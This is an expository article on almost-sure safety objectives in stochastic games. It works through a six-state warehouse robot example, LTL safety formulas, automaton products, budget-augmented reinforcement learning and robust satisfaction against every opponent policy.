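# Almost-sure safety against every opponent policy: never reaching a bad set, from temporal logic to verification and synthesis

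## Background: a controller, an opponent and a set of bad states

The simplest kind of safety objective is a set of bad states that the system must never enter. For example, a mobile robot must never hit anyone, and an intruder must never gain control of a network. Two kinds of uncertainty make this hard to guarantee. Some events are random, with probabilities that an engineer can estimate, such as whether a brake grips on a dusty floor. Others depend on someone else's decisions, for which there may be no reliable probabilities. The standard model that includes both is the stochastic game, in which one player controls the system, another makes the remaining decisions, and chance determines the random events.

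Alonzo Church and Richard Büchi independently posed the original, non-probabilistic problem of how to construct a system that meets its specification when it controls only some of the decisions. As Chatterjee and Henzinger recount in *A Survey of Stochastic ω-Regular Games*, Michael Rabin solved it with logics on trees, and Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved it with games. Algorithms for probabilistic programs came in the 1980s. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), the original motive was that randomised algorithms had turned out to be very hard to prove correct, especially when several processes run at once. Researchers have since used stochastic games to model an attacker and a defender in a secure network, and to plan for the worst-case behaviour of a cloud service's environment.

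### States, actions and chance

A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, at the level of detail the modeller has chosen. An *action* is a choice available in a state. Time moves in steps, and there are finitely many states and actions. For a state s and an action a, the *transition probability* δ(s, a)(t) is the probability that the next state is t. For fixed s and a, these probabilities add up to one over all t. The *support* is the set of states t with positive probability, so it shows which states can come next but not how likely each is.

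With a single decision-maker, the result is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives a small example in which a robot moves over a grid of six cells. When the robot tries to go east from one of the cells, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. The support of that action contains the eastern cell and the robot's current cell, and it would contain the same two cells if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01.

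A *stochastic game* adds a second decision-maker. The *controller* is the player whose behaviour the designer chooses, and the *opponent* makes the other choices. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) lists several other pairs of names for the two players, including Eve and Adam, Circle and Square, and Min and Max. It also counts chance as half a player, which is why some authors write of "2½-player games" and call an MDP a "1½-player game". In work on control, the second player is often the environment, as in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

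Stochastic games come in two forms. In a *turn-based* game, every state belongs to one player, who alone picks the action there. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker give the example of a human operator who tells a robot to go east or west, after which the robot picks its speed. In a *simultaneous-move* game (most papers say *concurrent*), both players pick an action in every state without knowing the other's choice, and the transition probabilities depend on the pair of actions. In their example, two robots cross a strip of three cells in opposite directions. If both head for the same cell, they crash with probability 0.1 and otherwise neither moves. Turn-based games are the special case of simultaneous-move games in which, in every state, at least one player has only one action.

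A turn-based opponent sees the controller's latest move and can respond to it, whereas players who move simultaneously choose without seeing each other's move, so being unpredictable can help. Anyone who plays rock-paper-scissors by a fixed rule loses to an opponent who knows the rule. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) uses this game to illustrate the remark that policies without randomness are generally useless when moves are simultaneous.

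### A warehouse with six states

The following turn-based game is small enough to work through by hand. A delivery robot waits at a loading bay, s0. It can hold its position or run an errand through either the wide left aisle or the narrow right aisle. Each aisle has a crossing, o1 on the left and o2 on the right, where the robot meets a forklift driven by someone else. If the driver stays calm and gives way, the robot finishes its errand and returns to the bay. If the driver pushes, the forklift pulls out in front of the robot.

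The robot's options depend on the aisle. In the left aisle, at s1, it can retreat to the bay, or it can brake and let the forklift pass, with a one in a hundred chance that the brake slips. In the right aisle, at s2, it has no room to back out and can only brake, on a worse floor where the brake fails one time in ten. State b is a collision.

| State | Who chooses | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
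| s0 (loading bay) | controller | hold | s0 |
| s0 | controller | left | o1 |
| s0 | controller | right | o2 |
| o1 (crossing, wide aisle) | opponent | calm | s0 |
| o1 | opponent | push | s1 |
| s1 (blocked, wide aisle) | controller | retreat | s0 |
| s1 | controller | brake | s0 with probability 0.99, b with probability 0.01 |
| o2 (crossing, narrow aisle) | opponent | calm | s0 |
| o2 | opponent | push | s2 |
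| s2 (blocked, narrow aisle) | controller | brake | s0 with probability 0.9, b with probability 0.1 |
| b (collision) | nobody | none | b |

The bad set contains only state b, which is *absorbing*, meaning that a play that enters it stays there. This suits the objective, because a single collision is a failure that nothing the robot does afterwards can repair. Only the two rows for braking involve chance. Some formats instead put chance in separate states, including those used by Chatterjee and Henzinger and by Phalakarn, Pruekprasert and Hasuo (2024) in *Winning Strategy Templates for Stochastic Parity Games towards Permissive and Resilient Control*. In Chatterjee and Henzinger's format, the example would need two extra states, one after each brake action, but would otherwise be the same game.

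Published experiments use similar floors. The warehouse in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) has corridors that can be too narrow for two units to pass each other. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) puts robots in a smart factory with the same problem and requires that they never collide. But both papers assign probabilities to the other vehicles' moves, which leaves the controller as the only decision-maker and makes the model an MDP.

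The six-state example has no such probabilities for the driver. One reason to leave them out, given in *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) for robots that work near people, is that a guarantee of safety requires the robot to prepare for the worst the human could do. The human in that paper's model sees the robot's action first and wants to make the robot's cost as high as possible. Real forklift drivers don't want this, but treating the driver as an opponent covers all drivers, including distracted ones, without a guess at how often they push. It can also make the robot too cautious, since a robot that plans for the worst driver may avoid an aisle that would have been safe with the drivers it actually meets.

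### Policies and the probabilities they determine

A *play* is an infinite sequence of states in which each state is a possible successor of the one before. In the example, one play alternates between s0 and o2 forever, which satisfies the safety objective. Another play goes through s0, o2 and s2 to b and then repeats b forever, which violates the objective.

A *policy*, which many papers call a strategy, is a complete rule for one player. It maps every finite history that ends in a state where that player moves to a probability distribution over the actions available there. Two distinctions matter:

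- A policy is *memoryless* if it depends only on the current state, and *history-dependent* if it may use the whole past. "Go right on odd-numbered visits to the bay and hold on even-numbered ones" needs memory, though only one bit of it.
- A policy is *deterministic* if it always puts probability one on a single action, and *randomised* otherwise. A robot that tosses a coin between left and right follows a randomised policy.

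The controller has six memoryless deterministic policies, from three choices at s0, two at s1 and one at s2, and the opponent has four. With memory, the driver has uncountably many policies, because each infinite sequence of calm and push is a different way to behave on successive visits to o2.

Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2012) note in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* that in turn-based games with a safety objective, both players have optimal policies that are memoryless and deterministic. A controller policy is optimal if it guarantees the highest probability of safety that any controller policy can guarantee. If the players move simultaneously, the controller may need to randomise even if nothing else in the game is random.

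Fixing the start state and both policies leaves an ordinary random process. The probability of each step is the probability that the player whose turn it is picks a given action, times the transition probability to the next state, summed over all actions that can lead there. The probability of a finite history is the product of its step probabilities. For example, if the robot goes right with probability ½ and the driver pushes with probability ½, the history s0, o2, s2, s0 has probability ½ × ½ × 0.9 = 0.225.

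Chatterjee and Henzinger call the set of all infinite plays that begin with a given finite history a *cone*, and they assign it the probability of that history. A standard theorem extends these probabilities uniquely to every event built from cones by taking complements, countable unions and countable intersections.

"The play never enters b" is such an event. The probabilities of finite histories determine its probability, even though the play is infinite. Any play that enters b does so for the first time at some finite step, so the probability of never entering b is one minus the total probability of all finite histories that end with a first visit to b.

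When both policies are fixed and memoryless, the process is a *Markov chain*, meaning that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. When only the controller's policy is fixed, and it is memoryless, the process is an MDP in which only the opponent makes decisions.

### One policy against two drivers

If a policy always goes right at s0, its choice at s1 makes no difference, because a robot that starts at the bay never reaches s1.

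If the robot always goes right and the driver always stays calm, the robot moves from s0 to o2, the driver gives way, and the robot returns to s0. Nothing random happens, so the two policies produce exactly one play, which never reaches b. Always going right is therefore safe against this driver.

If the driver always pushes, each round starts at s0 and passes through o2 to s2, where the brake returns the robot to s0 with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails. The robot therefore survives n rounds with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.35 after ten rounds and 0.00003 after a hundred. The first collision happens in the tenth round on average. Since 0.9ⁿ tends to zero as n grows, the probability that the robot never collides is zero.

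Only the driver differed between the two cases. Other drivers can give probabilities in between. A driver who pushes only at the first meeting leaves the robot with a 0.9 chance of never colliding, and one who pushes only at the first k meetings leaves it with a 0.9ᵏ chance. The probability that always going right is safe is therefore undefined until we specify the driver.

Trial runs are limited evidence that the robot will never collide. If a driver pushes at random, once in a hundred meetings on average, the robot survives n rounds with probability 0.999ⁿ. A test of a hundred rounds would then pass without a collision about nine times in ten, yet the probability of surviving for ever is again zero. A driver could also stay calm for a thousand rounds and push in every round after that. Nobody could tell this driver from the perfectly calm one during the first thousand rounds, but a collision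 would eventually happen with probability one.

The robot must choose a policy before it knows which driver it will meet at the crossing. What must that policy achieve to count as safe against every driver, including drivers who remember the past, act at random or know in advance what the robot will do?

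## Writing "never reach the bad set" in temporal logic

To answer that question, we first need to state exactly what "never colliding" requires of a single play. Researchers usually write such statements in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps.

### Formulas about one play

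LTL formulas refer to labels rather than states. The modeller chooses a finite set of yes-or-no labels, known as *atomic propositions*, and a *labelling function* L that gives each state the set of labels that hold there. In the warehouse, the collision state b has the label bad, and for now the other five states have none. Each play produces a *trace*, the sequence of its states' label sets. Two plays with the same trace satisfy the same formulas.

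Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build their formulas from labels, "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators, next (X) and until (U). Eventually (F) and always (G) are abbreviations. If φ and ψ are formulas and p is a label, the rules are:

| Formula | Holds at step i if |
|---|---|
| p | the state at step i has the label p |
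| X φ | φ holds at step i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i to j − 1 |
| F φ, short for true U φ | φ holds at some step j ≥ i |
| G φ, short for ¬F ¬φ | φ holds at every step j ≥ i |

A play satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Operators can be nested. If s0 had the label bay, G F bay would mean that at every step the robot is in the bay or will be there at a later step, so it is in the bay infinitely often.

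The safety objective is G ¬bad. By the last row of the table, this is short for ¬F ¬¬bad, which simplifies to ¬F bad. Every play therefore satisfies exactly one of G ¬bad and F bad. The play s0, o2, s2, b, b, … satisfies F bad, because bad holds at step 3.

### From one play to a probability

A policy usually allows many plays, some of which may satisfy the formula while others violate it. Once both players' policies are fixed, P≥λ[φ] means that the plays satisfying φ have a total probability of at least λ. Almost-sure safety is P≥1[G ¬bad]. A full specification must also define the set of opponent policies for which this has to hold.

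Negating a probability-one statement is different from negating the formula inside it. The negation of "safe with probability one" is "a collision has positive probability", which is much weaker than "a collision has probability one". For example, suppose the robot always goes right and the driver pushes at the first meeting only. Then G ¬bad has probability 0.9 and F bad has probability 0.1, so P≥1[G ¬bad] and P≥1[F bad] are both false.

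Another way to extend a formula from one play to many is to require it to hold on all of them. Branching-time logics such as CTL (computation tree logic) do this with the quantifier A, which means "on all plays". AG ¬bad is true in a state if no play from that state ever reaches b. This formula involves no probabilities and expresses sure safety, whereas P≥1[G ¬bad] expresses almost-sure safety.

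In general, P≥1 is a weaker requirement than A, because it ignores exceptions whose total probability is zero. If the robot always goes right and the driver always pushes, F bad has probability one, but AF bad is false because there is a play in which the brake grips every time. For G ¬bad, the two requirements are equivalent in a finite model, because any play that violates it reaches bad after finitely many steps, and that finite history has positive probability.

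### Safety, liveness and the difference between them

G ¬bad belongs to a class of properties whose violations are always complete after finitely many steps. Here a *property* is any set of infinite sequences, and the sequences in the set are the acceptable ones. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, define a *bad prefix* of a property as a finite sequence that has no acceptable infinite continuation. A property is a *safety property* if every unacceptable sequence begins with a bad prefix. The bad prefixes of G ¬bad are the finite traces in which bad occurs at least once.

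The definition covers all continuations, including those that the rules of the game exclude, so G ¬bad would still be a safety property if the robot could drive on after a collision. A deadline is also a safety property, because a robot that must reach o1 within 30 steps has failed once 30 steps pass without a visit.

Without the deadline, the requirement is no longer a safety property, because however long the robot has waited, it could still go to o1 later. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) call a property a *liveness property* if every finite sequence has at least one acceptable continuation. F goal and G F bay are examples, because no step makes the failure to satisfy them final.

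Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The construction is short:

1. Let S contain every infinite sequence that has no bad prefix of P. S is a safety property, and it contains all of P.
2. Let V contain every sequence that is in P or outside S.
3. A sequence that belongs to both S and V must be in P, and every sequence in P belongs to both. The intersection of S and V is therefore exactly P.
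4. V is a liveness property. Take any finite sequence. If it is a bad prefix of P, all its continuations are outside S and so in V. If it is not, at least one continuation is in P and so in V.

The original proof uses topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets. The split matters in practice because the two parts need different kinds of proof. According to Alpern and Schneider, a safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A liveness proof uses a measure of progress that cannot decrease forever.

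"Avoid bad states until the goal is reached" is a natural requirement that combines safety and liveness. If o1 is labelled goal, the requirement is written ¬bad U goal. A robot that stays in the bay forever violates this formula because it never reaches o1. But none of its finite histories is a bad prefix, since the robot could always go left at the next step, so the formula is not a safety property. It is not a liveness property either, because once the robot has crashed before visiting o1, no continuation can satisfy the formula.

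The *weak until* operator, W, drops the requirement that the robot reach the goal. The formula ¬bad W goal means (¬bad U goal) ∨ G ¬bad, where ∨ is "or". The robot must avoid bad states until it reaches the goal, and if it never reaches the goal, it must avoid them forever. The robot that holds forever therefore satisfies the weak form. Every violation now has a bad prefix, namely the history up to a bad state that came before any visit to the goal. The original formula is equivalent to (¬bad W goal) ∧ F goal, which is the split given by the theorem. The methods for never reaching a bad set apply only to the first half.

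### A rule about the past becomes a set of states

Many safety rules depend on what happened earlier. Take the rule "never enter the vault after the alarm unless someone has reset it". As a formula, with → for "if … then", this is

G (alarm → (¬vault W reset)).

To apply the rule to the warehouse, suppose the narrow aisle runs through a vault, so o2 is labeled vault. The alarm sounds when the forklift pulls out in the wide aisle, so s1 is labeled alarm. A panel at the wide crossing resets the alarm whenever the robot arrives there, so o1 is labeled reset. The bad set of the six-state game does not capture this rule, because entering o2 is sometimes allowed and sometimes forbidden, and the current state does not determine which.

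A *deterministic finite automaton* can keep track of the missing information. It is a machine with finitely many internal states that reads the trace one step at a time, and its current state and the next label fix its next state. For this rule, three states are enough:

| Automaton state | After alarm | After reset | After vault | After no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear (start) | armed | clear | clear | clear |
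| armed | armed | clear | violated | armed |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The automaton *accepts* a finite trace if the trace ends in the violated state, and the traces it accepts are exactly the bad prefixes of the rule. A trace that ends in clear or armed is not a bad prefix, because some continuation always satisfies the rule, for example one with no further labels.

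The *product* runs the game and the automaton side by side. Its states are pairs (s, q) of a game state and an automaton state, and the player who moves in s also moves in (s, q). From (s, q), an action a leads to (t, r) with the original probability δ(s, a)(t) if the automaton moves from q to r on reading the labels of t, and with probability zero otherwise. The new bad set consists of all pairs whose automaton state is violated.

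A play might begin at (s0, clear). Going right leads to (o2, clear), which the rule allows, and going left leads to (o1, clear). If the driver pushes there, the next pair is (s1, armed), and a retreat takes the robot to (s0, armed). Going right now leads to (o2, violated), a bad state. Going left again leads to (o1, clear), where the panel resets the alarm, though the driver can immediately set it off again. The loading bay appears in two non-bad states, (s0, clear) and (s0, armed), and the robot can go right without breaking the rule only from the first. Of the 18 possible pairs, 14 are reachable from the start. To forbid collisions as well, the designer adds the pairs that contain b to the bad set.

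The automaton adds no choices and no randomness, so each play of the game corresponds to one play of the product with the same probability. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use this fact for MDPs in *RECREG*, a method for shielding learning agents. In an MDP, the probability that a policy satisfies a safety property is one minus the probability that it reaches an accepting pair. The same equation holds in a game once both policies are fixed. A policy that depends only on the current pair is memoryless in the product, but it needs memory in the original warehouse because the robot must remember whether the alarm is armed.

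### How large the automaton can get

The alarm rule needs three automaton states, but other formulas need far more. Kupferman and Vardi proved that an automaton for all the bad prefixes of a safety formula of length n needs at most 2^(2^O(n)) states, where O(n) means at most a constant times n. They also found formulas that need at least 2^(2^Ω(√n)) states, where Ω(√n) means at least a constant times √n. The worst case is therefore doubly exponential.

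The upper bound comes from two exponential steps. The first translates the formula into a *nondeterministic* automaton, which may have several next states and accepts a sequence if some series of choices among them succeeds. The second replaces this automaton with a deterministic one that tracks the set of all states the nondeterministic one could be in. An automaton with m states has 2^m such sets.

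For the lower bound, Kupferman and Vardi used a rule that depends on whether the binary word of length k after a marker has appeared before it. There are 2^k such words, so the automaton must distinguish 2^(2^k) possible sets of words already seen. A formula whose length grows only as k² can express the rule, which is why the bound contains a square root.

If the task is only to check whether a system can violate a formula, a smaller automaton is often enough. Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton *fine* if it accepts at least one bad prefix of every violating sequence, but not necessarily all of them. For the safety formulas they expect in practice, a fine automaton is no larger than the nondeterministic one from the first step. But a nondeterministic automaton can fail in a game, because the right guess may depend on moves the opponent has not yet made. The standard remedy is to make the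 automaton deterministic, which can bring back the second exponential.

### A spending limit becomes a set of states

Designers often limit a total cost instead of forbidding an event. Suppose action a in state s has a safety cost l(s, a) ≥ 0, and the total over the whole play must not exceed a budget d. Because costs are never negative, a total that exceeds d stays above d. Any history whose total exceeds d is therefore a bad prefix, so the limit is a safety property.

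Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turned this observation into a method for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error. They add the remaining budget z to the state. Their formulation allows for a discount factor γ, which multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, and updates the budget by

z₀ = d,  zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − l(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ.

Dividing the remaining budget by γ keeps the rule the same at every step. With γ = 0.5, d = 1.5 and a cost of 1 at each of the first two steps, z goes from 1.5 to 1 and then to 0. The discounted total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which equals the budget, so any further cost makes z negative. The bad set is the set of all states with z < 0.

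If there is no discount and costs are whole numbers, z acts as a counter. If the robot may brake at most twice, z takes the values 2, 1, 0 and "overspent", so the warehouse grows to at most 24 states. With discounting or fractional costs, z can take infinitely many values, so the product may be infinite.

Sootla and colleagues train the agent to minimise its task cost, which they make infinite whenever z is negative. If the best policy has a finite expected cost, it must keep z ≥ 0 with probability one, since even a tiny chance of an infinite cost would make the expectation infinite. A computer cannot train on infinite costs, so the algorithm uses a large finite penalty. This weakens the guarantee, because a policy with a small enough chance of violation can still have the lowest expected cost.

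The experiments of Sootla and colleagues fit this. On a pendulum swing-up task, all test runs of their method stayed within budget. On harder navigation tasks, a few runs exceeded it. On a double pendulum, increasing the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the budget, but the number rose again at penalties of 10,000 and more, which the researchers attribute to numerical problems.

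Later work has kept the extra state variable. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same update and carries a list of budgets when there are several kinds of cost. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, require the expected *excess* over the budget to be at most zero. The excess is never negative, so its expectation can be zero only if the agent stays within budget with probability one, which is almost-sure safety. In training they allow a tolerance of one millionth. The learned policy did not meet the requirement on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, where their best version still incurred an average cost of 1.5 per episode with a budget of zero.

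Tracking costs in the state does not always produce a bad set. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) limits a long-run average, and its running total can fall as well as rise. Lower costs later can offset any early excess, so no finite history is a bad prefix and there is no set of states to avoid. The paper instead uses a penalty that depends on the running total.

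### What a bad set cannot express

A limit on *expected* cost cannot be written as "never reach the bad set". Suppose one policy has a cost of 1,000 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, while another has a cost of 1,000 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise. Their expected costs are 10 and 20, so a limit of 10 accepts only the first. But both policies can produce exactly the same plays, so a rule that certain states must never occur accepts both or rejects both.

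Expected-cost limits are nevertheless the usual safety constraint in reinforcement learning. Moghimi and Ávila Pires object that such limits let a policy combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time. Sootla and colleagues observed something similar on the double pendulum, where agents under an average limit favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on expected total cost does not make each individual action safe. A limit of zero is the exception, because if entering b costs 1 and everything else costs 0, requiring an expected cost of zero is equivalent to requiring P≥1[G ¬bad].

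A bad set also cannot express requirements that compare plays with each other. Suppose the robot's route must not reveal whether it is carrying medicine. Always going left is acceptable, and so is always going right. The bad set must therefore permit going left with medicine and going right without it. But a robot that goes left exactly when it carries medicine produces only these permitted plays, and its route always reveals its cargo. Detecting this violation requires comparing plays, whereas a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense holds or fails for each play separately. Computer scientists call such requirements *hyperproperties*.

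A formula covers only the harms that someone has modelled and labelled. If a robot stays in the bay forever, it satisfies G ¬bad with certainty. But if the bay is also the building's fire exit, the robot is blocking it, and no state in the model has a label for that. The modeller could add a label and apply the same methods, but cannot tell from the logic that one is missing.

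## What it means to satisfy the objective against every opponent policy

Almost-sure safety, P≥1[G ¬bad], becomes a complete specification once the designer names the set of opponent policies against which it must hold. Call this set Σ. A controller policy π *robustly satisfies* G ¬bad from a state s if

Pr(s, π, σ)[G ¬bad] = 1 for every σ in Σ,

where the left-hand side is the probability that a play from s never reaches the bad set when the controller follows π and the opponent follows σ.

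In the warehouse, let Σ contain every policy the driver could follow, including policies with memory and randomness. A robot that holds in the bay forever robustly satisfies the objective from s0, because it never meets the driver. So does a robot that always goes left and retreats whenever the forklift blocks it, because none of its moves can lead to b. A robot that always goes left but brakes instead of retreating fails, as does one that always goes right. From o2, however, every robot policy fails, because the driver can push and the robot can then only brake.

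### Where the definition comes from

Kupferman and Vardi introduced the term in *Robust satisfaction* (1999) and credit a 1991 paper with first posing the problem. They distinguish a *closed* system, whose behaviour depends only on its own state, from an *open* one, which interacts with an environment. An open system M robustly satisfies a property if M combined with any environment M′ satisfies it. In game terms, M is a controller with a fixed policy and M′ is the opponent. Their systems can make arbitrary choices but have no probabilities, so the property must hold outright rather than with probability one.

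Their example is a cash machine that waits for a customer, reads the request, and accepts a deposit or pays out a withdrawal. Considered alone, the machine can always receive money eventually, which is written AG EF get in CTL, where E means "on at least one play". But if every customer withdraws, the machine never receives any money, so it does not robustly satisfy the property.

Ordinary and robust satisfaction differ only for properties that require something to remain possible. Kupferman and Vardi note that the two notions coincide for LTL formulas such as G ¬bad. An ordinary check already covers every run the machine could produce on any input, and an environment can only restrict the inputs. For CTL, robust checking takes exponential time in the worst case. *Verification of open systems* (2006) therefore compares it to deciding whether any system satisfies a formula, which is usually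 much harder than checking one system.

### One bad opponent is enough

A policy fails to satisfy the objective robustly if a collision has positive probability against even one opponent policy in Σ. The driver who pushes only at the first meeting refutes the claim that always going right is robustly safe, and would do so even if the collision probability were one in a billion. Proving such a claim requires an argument that covers every policy in Σ.

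A designer can also look at the worst case for a fixed policy, which is the infimum (greatest lower bound) over Σ of the probability of staying safe. This infimum is 1 exactly when the probability is 1 against each opponent separately, so it determines whether the policy satisfies the objective. If one opponent lowers the probability to 0.999, the infimum is at most 0.999, and if no opponent lowers it below 1, the infimum is 1.

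The same reasoning doesn't work for weaker guarantees. Suppose Σ contains only drivers who push finitely often. If the robot always goes right, it survives with probability 0.9ᵏ against a driver who pushes k times. This probability is positive for each driver, but its infimum over all k is zero, so no positive lower bound holds against all of them.

### The order of the quantifiers

To show that a safe policy exists, the designer must find a single policy that works against every opponent. This requirement is easy to confuse with several similar statements. In the table, φ is the objective, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

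| Name | Statement |
|---|---|
| Sure | ∃π ∀σ: every play that can occur under π and σ satisfies φ |
| Almost-sure | ∃π ∀σ: φ has probability 1 |
| Limit-sure | ∀ε > 0 ∃π ∀σ: φ has probability above 1 − ε |
| One policy per opponent | ∀σ ∃π: φ has probability 1 |

*Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) describes two snowball games that separate the first three rows. In both, the players move simultaneously and the controller wants to reach a target. In *left-or-right*, the controller throws a snowball at one of two windows each round while the opponent stands behind one of them, and the game ends when the snowball hits the opponent. If the controller chooses the window by tossing a fair coin, it hits with probability ½ each round whatever the opponent does, so it eventually hits with probability one. It still cannot win surely, because it could guess wrong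 every time.

In *hide-or-run*, the controller is hiding behind a hill and wants to get home, and the opponent has one snowball. Each round, the controller hides or runs while the opponent waits or throws. If the controller runs while the opponent waits, it gets home. If it hides while the opponent throws, it can also get home, since the snowball is gone. If it runs while the opponent throws, the snowball hits it and it loses.

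If the controller runs with a small probability p in each round, it gets home with probability at least 1 − p, because a throw catches it running with probability at most p. It can make p as small as it likes, so it wins limit-surely. But no policy wins with probability one, because the opponent can wait forever if the controller never runs, and can otherwise throw in a round when the controller might run.

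The same game shows the difference between the second and fourth rows. Suppose the opponent must be memoryless and so throws with the same probability q in every round. For each such opponent, the controller has a policy that wins with probability one, which is to hide forever if q is positive and to run at once if q is zero. But no single policy wins with probability one against all of these opponents.

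If the opponent can count rounds, however, even the fourth row fails. Suppose it throws with probability ¼ in the first round, and this probability halves each round. The probability that it never throws is then about 0.58, which defeats a controller that always hides. In each round it also has a positive chance of throwing, which defeats a controller that ever runs. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that, in general, an opponent needs infinite memory to spoil almost-sure reaching.

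For never reaching a bad set, all four rows are equivalent in finite games if both players can use memory and randomness. Part of the reason is that the player who avoids a set always has an optimal memoryless policy, while the player who wants to reach it may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the best probability (*Strategy Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games with Safety and Reachability Objectives*, 2015). According to *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026), designers typically use sure winning for critical requirements and almost-sure winning for good performance in a random environment. Because of the equivalence, they don't have to choose between the two when the requirement is to avoid a bad set.

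### What the opponent can do

"Every opponent" means every policy in Σ, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how the modeller defines Σ. The modeller must first decide which actions the opponent has. If the forklift in the warehouse could also drive into the loading bay, holding there might no longer be safe. A proof about the original model covers only the actions in that model, so it would not apply to this case.

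Whether Σ includes policies that use memory or randomness also matters. Suppose a robot always goes left. When the forklift blocks it, the robot brakes if the driver was calm at the previous meeting and retreats otherwise. A driver who is always calm never blocks the robot, and one who always pushes only makes it retreat. The robot is therefore safe if Σ contains only memoryless deterministic policies. But a driver who is calm once and then pushes causes a collision with probability 0.01. If the driver tosses a coin at each meeting, a calm meeting is followed by a push infinitely often with probability one, so a collision eventually happens with probability one.

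The opponent may also know the controller's policy. Niu and Clark (2019), in *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, model an attacker who tampers with the commands sent to a machine. The controller commits to a policy first. The attacker can watch for as long as it likes and then picks the attack that works best against that policy. Economists call this a *Stackelberg game*, with a leader and a follower. Niu and Clark maximise, over controller policies μ, the minimum over attacker policies τ of the probability that the formula holds:

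max over μ, min over τ of Pr(μ, τ)[φ].

If this value is 1 for G ¬bad, the maximising policy is robustly safe. Robust satisfaction covers an attacker who knows π and plays the best response to it, because the definition fixes π before requiring the objective to hold for every σ. If Σ contains all policies, it contains that best response, whether or not a real opponent would know enough to find it.

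Niu and Clark consider only memoryless policies for both the controller and the attacker. In a finite model with a safety objective, this restriction does not weaken the attacker against a memoryless controller. The attacker then faces an MDP, in which some memoryless policy maximizes the probability of reaching the bad set.

An opponent can know the controller's policy without seeing its current action. In left-or-right, an opponent who knows that the controller tosses a coin still can't predict the next throw, so the snowball eventually hits with probability one. If the opponent saw each throw before choosing a window, it would dodge every time, and that probability would fall to zero. Niu and Clark make the same point with a robot that advances only when it and the attacker both choose "move". Their example doesn't work as described, because an attacker who always chooses "stay" stops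 the robot even if the robot randomises.

For almost-sure safety, seeing the controller's current action gives the opponent no extra power. Suppose an opponent who sees each action can cause a collision with positive probability. Then some finite history with positive probability ends in a collision. An opponent who can't see the actions can guess the ones in that history and respond in the same way. The guesses are all correct with positive probability, so this opponent can also cause a collision with positive probability, which violates the guarantee.

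Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli (2012), in *Control of Probabilistic Systems under Dynamic, Partially Known Environments*, study deterministic policies for reaching a set of goal states. They prove that the best probability the controller can guarantee is the same whether the players alternate their choices step by step or each fixes a complete policy at the start. The controller goes first in both versions, and an opponent who knows a deterministic policy can work out each action in advance. The result therefore does not cover a controller that randomises or an opponent who has to commit first.

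A designer who finds Σ too broad can add an assumption about the opponent. Kupferman and Vardi show how to turn an assumption into part of the property: M satisfies ψ under the assumption φ if M robustly satisfies φ → ψ. In the warehouse, give s2 the label pushed. A robot that always goes right then robustly satisfies

(G ¬pushed) → G ¬bad,

because it can only crash after the driver has pushed. The formula makes the assumption explicit, but it offers no protection against a driver who breaks it. Conversely, a designer can widen the worst case, as *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) does by including uncertain transition probabilities. Limits on what the controller itself can see are a separate matter, and they can make a safe policy impossible to carry out.

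### Guarantees for fewer opponents

A designer with data on real drivers may prefer to average over them. Suppose 99 drivers in 100 always stay calm and the other one always pushes. Against a randomly chosen driver, the robot that always goes right stays safe forever with probability 0.99, but against the driver who pushes, it is certain to collide eventually. Even an average of exactly 1 would show safety only against drivers like those in the population.

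Wongpiromsarn and Frazzoli compared average-case and worst-case planning for a car on a road divided into nine cells. The car had to reach the far end without hitting a pedestrian, who might cross or stay on one side. It had a probabilistic model of each kind of pedestrian but did not know which one applied, and the model could change along the way. The best achievable probability of success was 0.9454 on average and 0.9033 in the worst case. The worst-case policy was slightly more aggressive, accelerating in two situations where the average-case policy slowed down. The worst case covered only switches between the two models, a much smaller class than all possible pedestrian behavior.

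Safety against the opponents met in training is narrower still. The robot that brakes only after a calm meeting would pass any amount of training with one driver who always stays calm and another who always pushes, but it could crash when it met a driver who did both. Niu and Clark add that a deliberate attacker, unlike random errors, can adapt to the controller's policy and may behave in ways that no earlier controller provoked.

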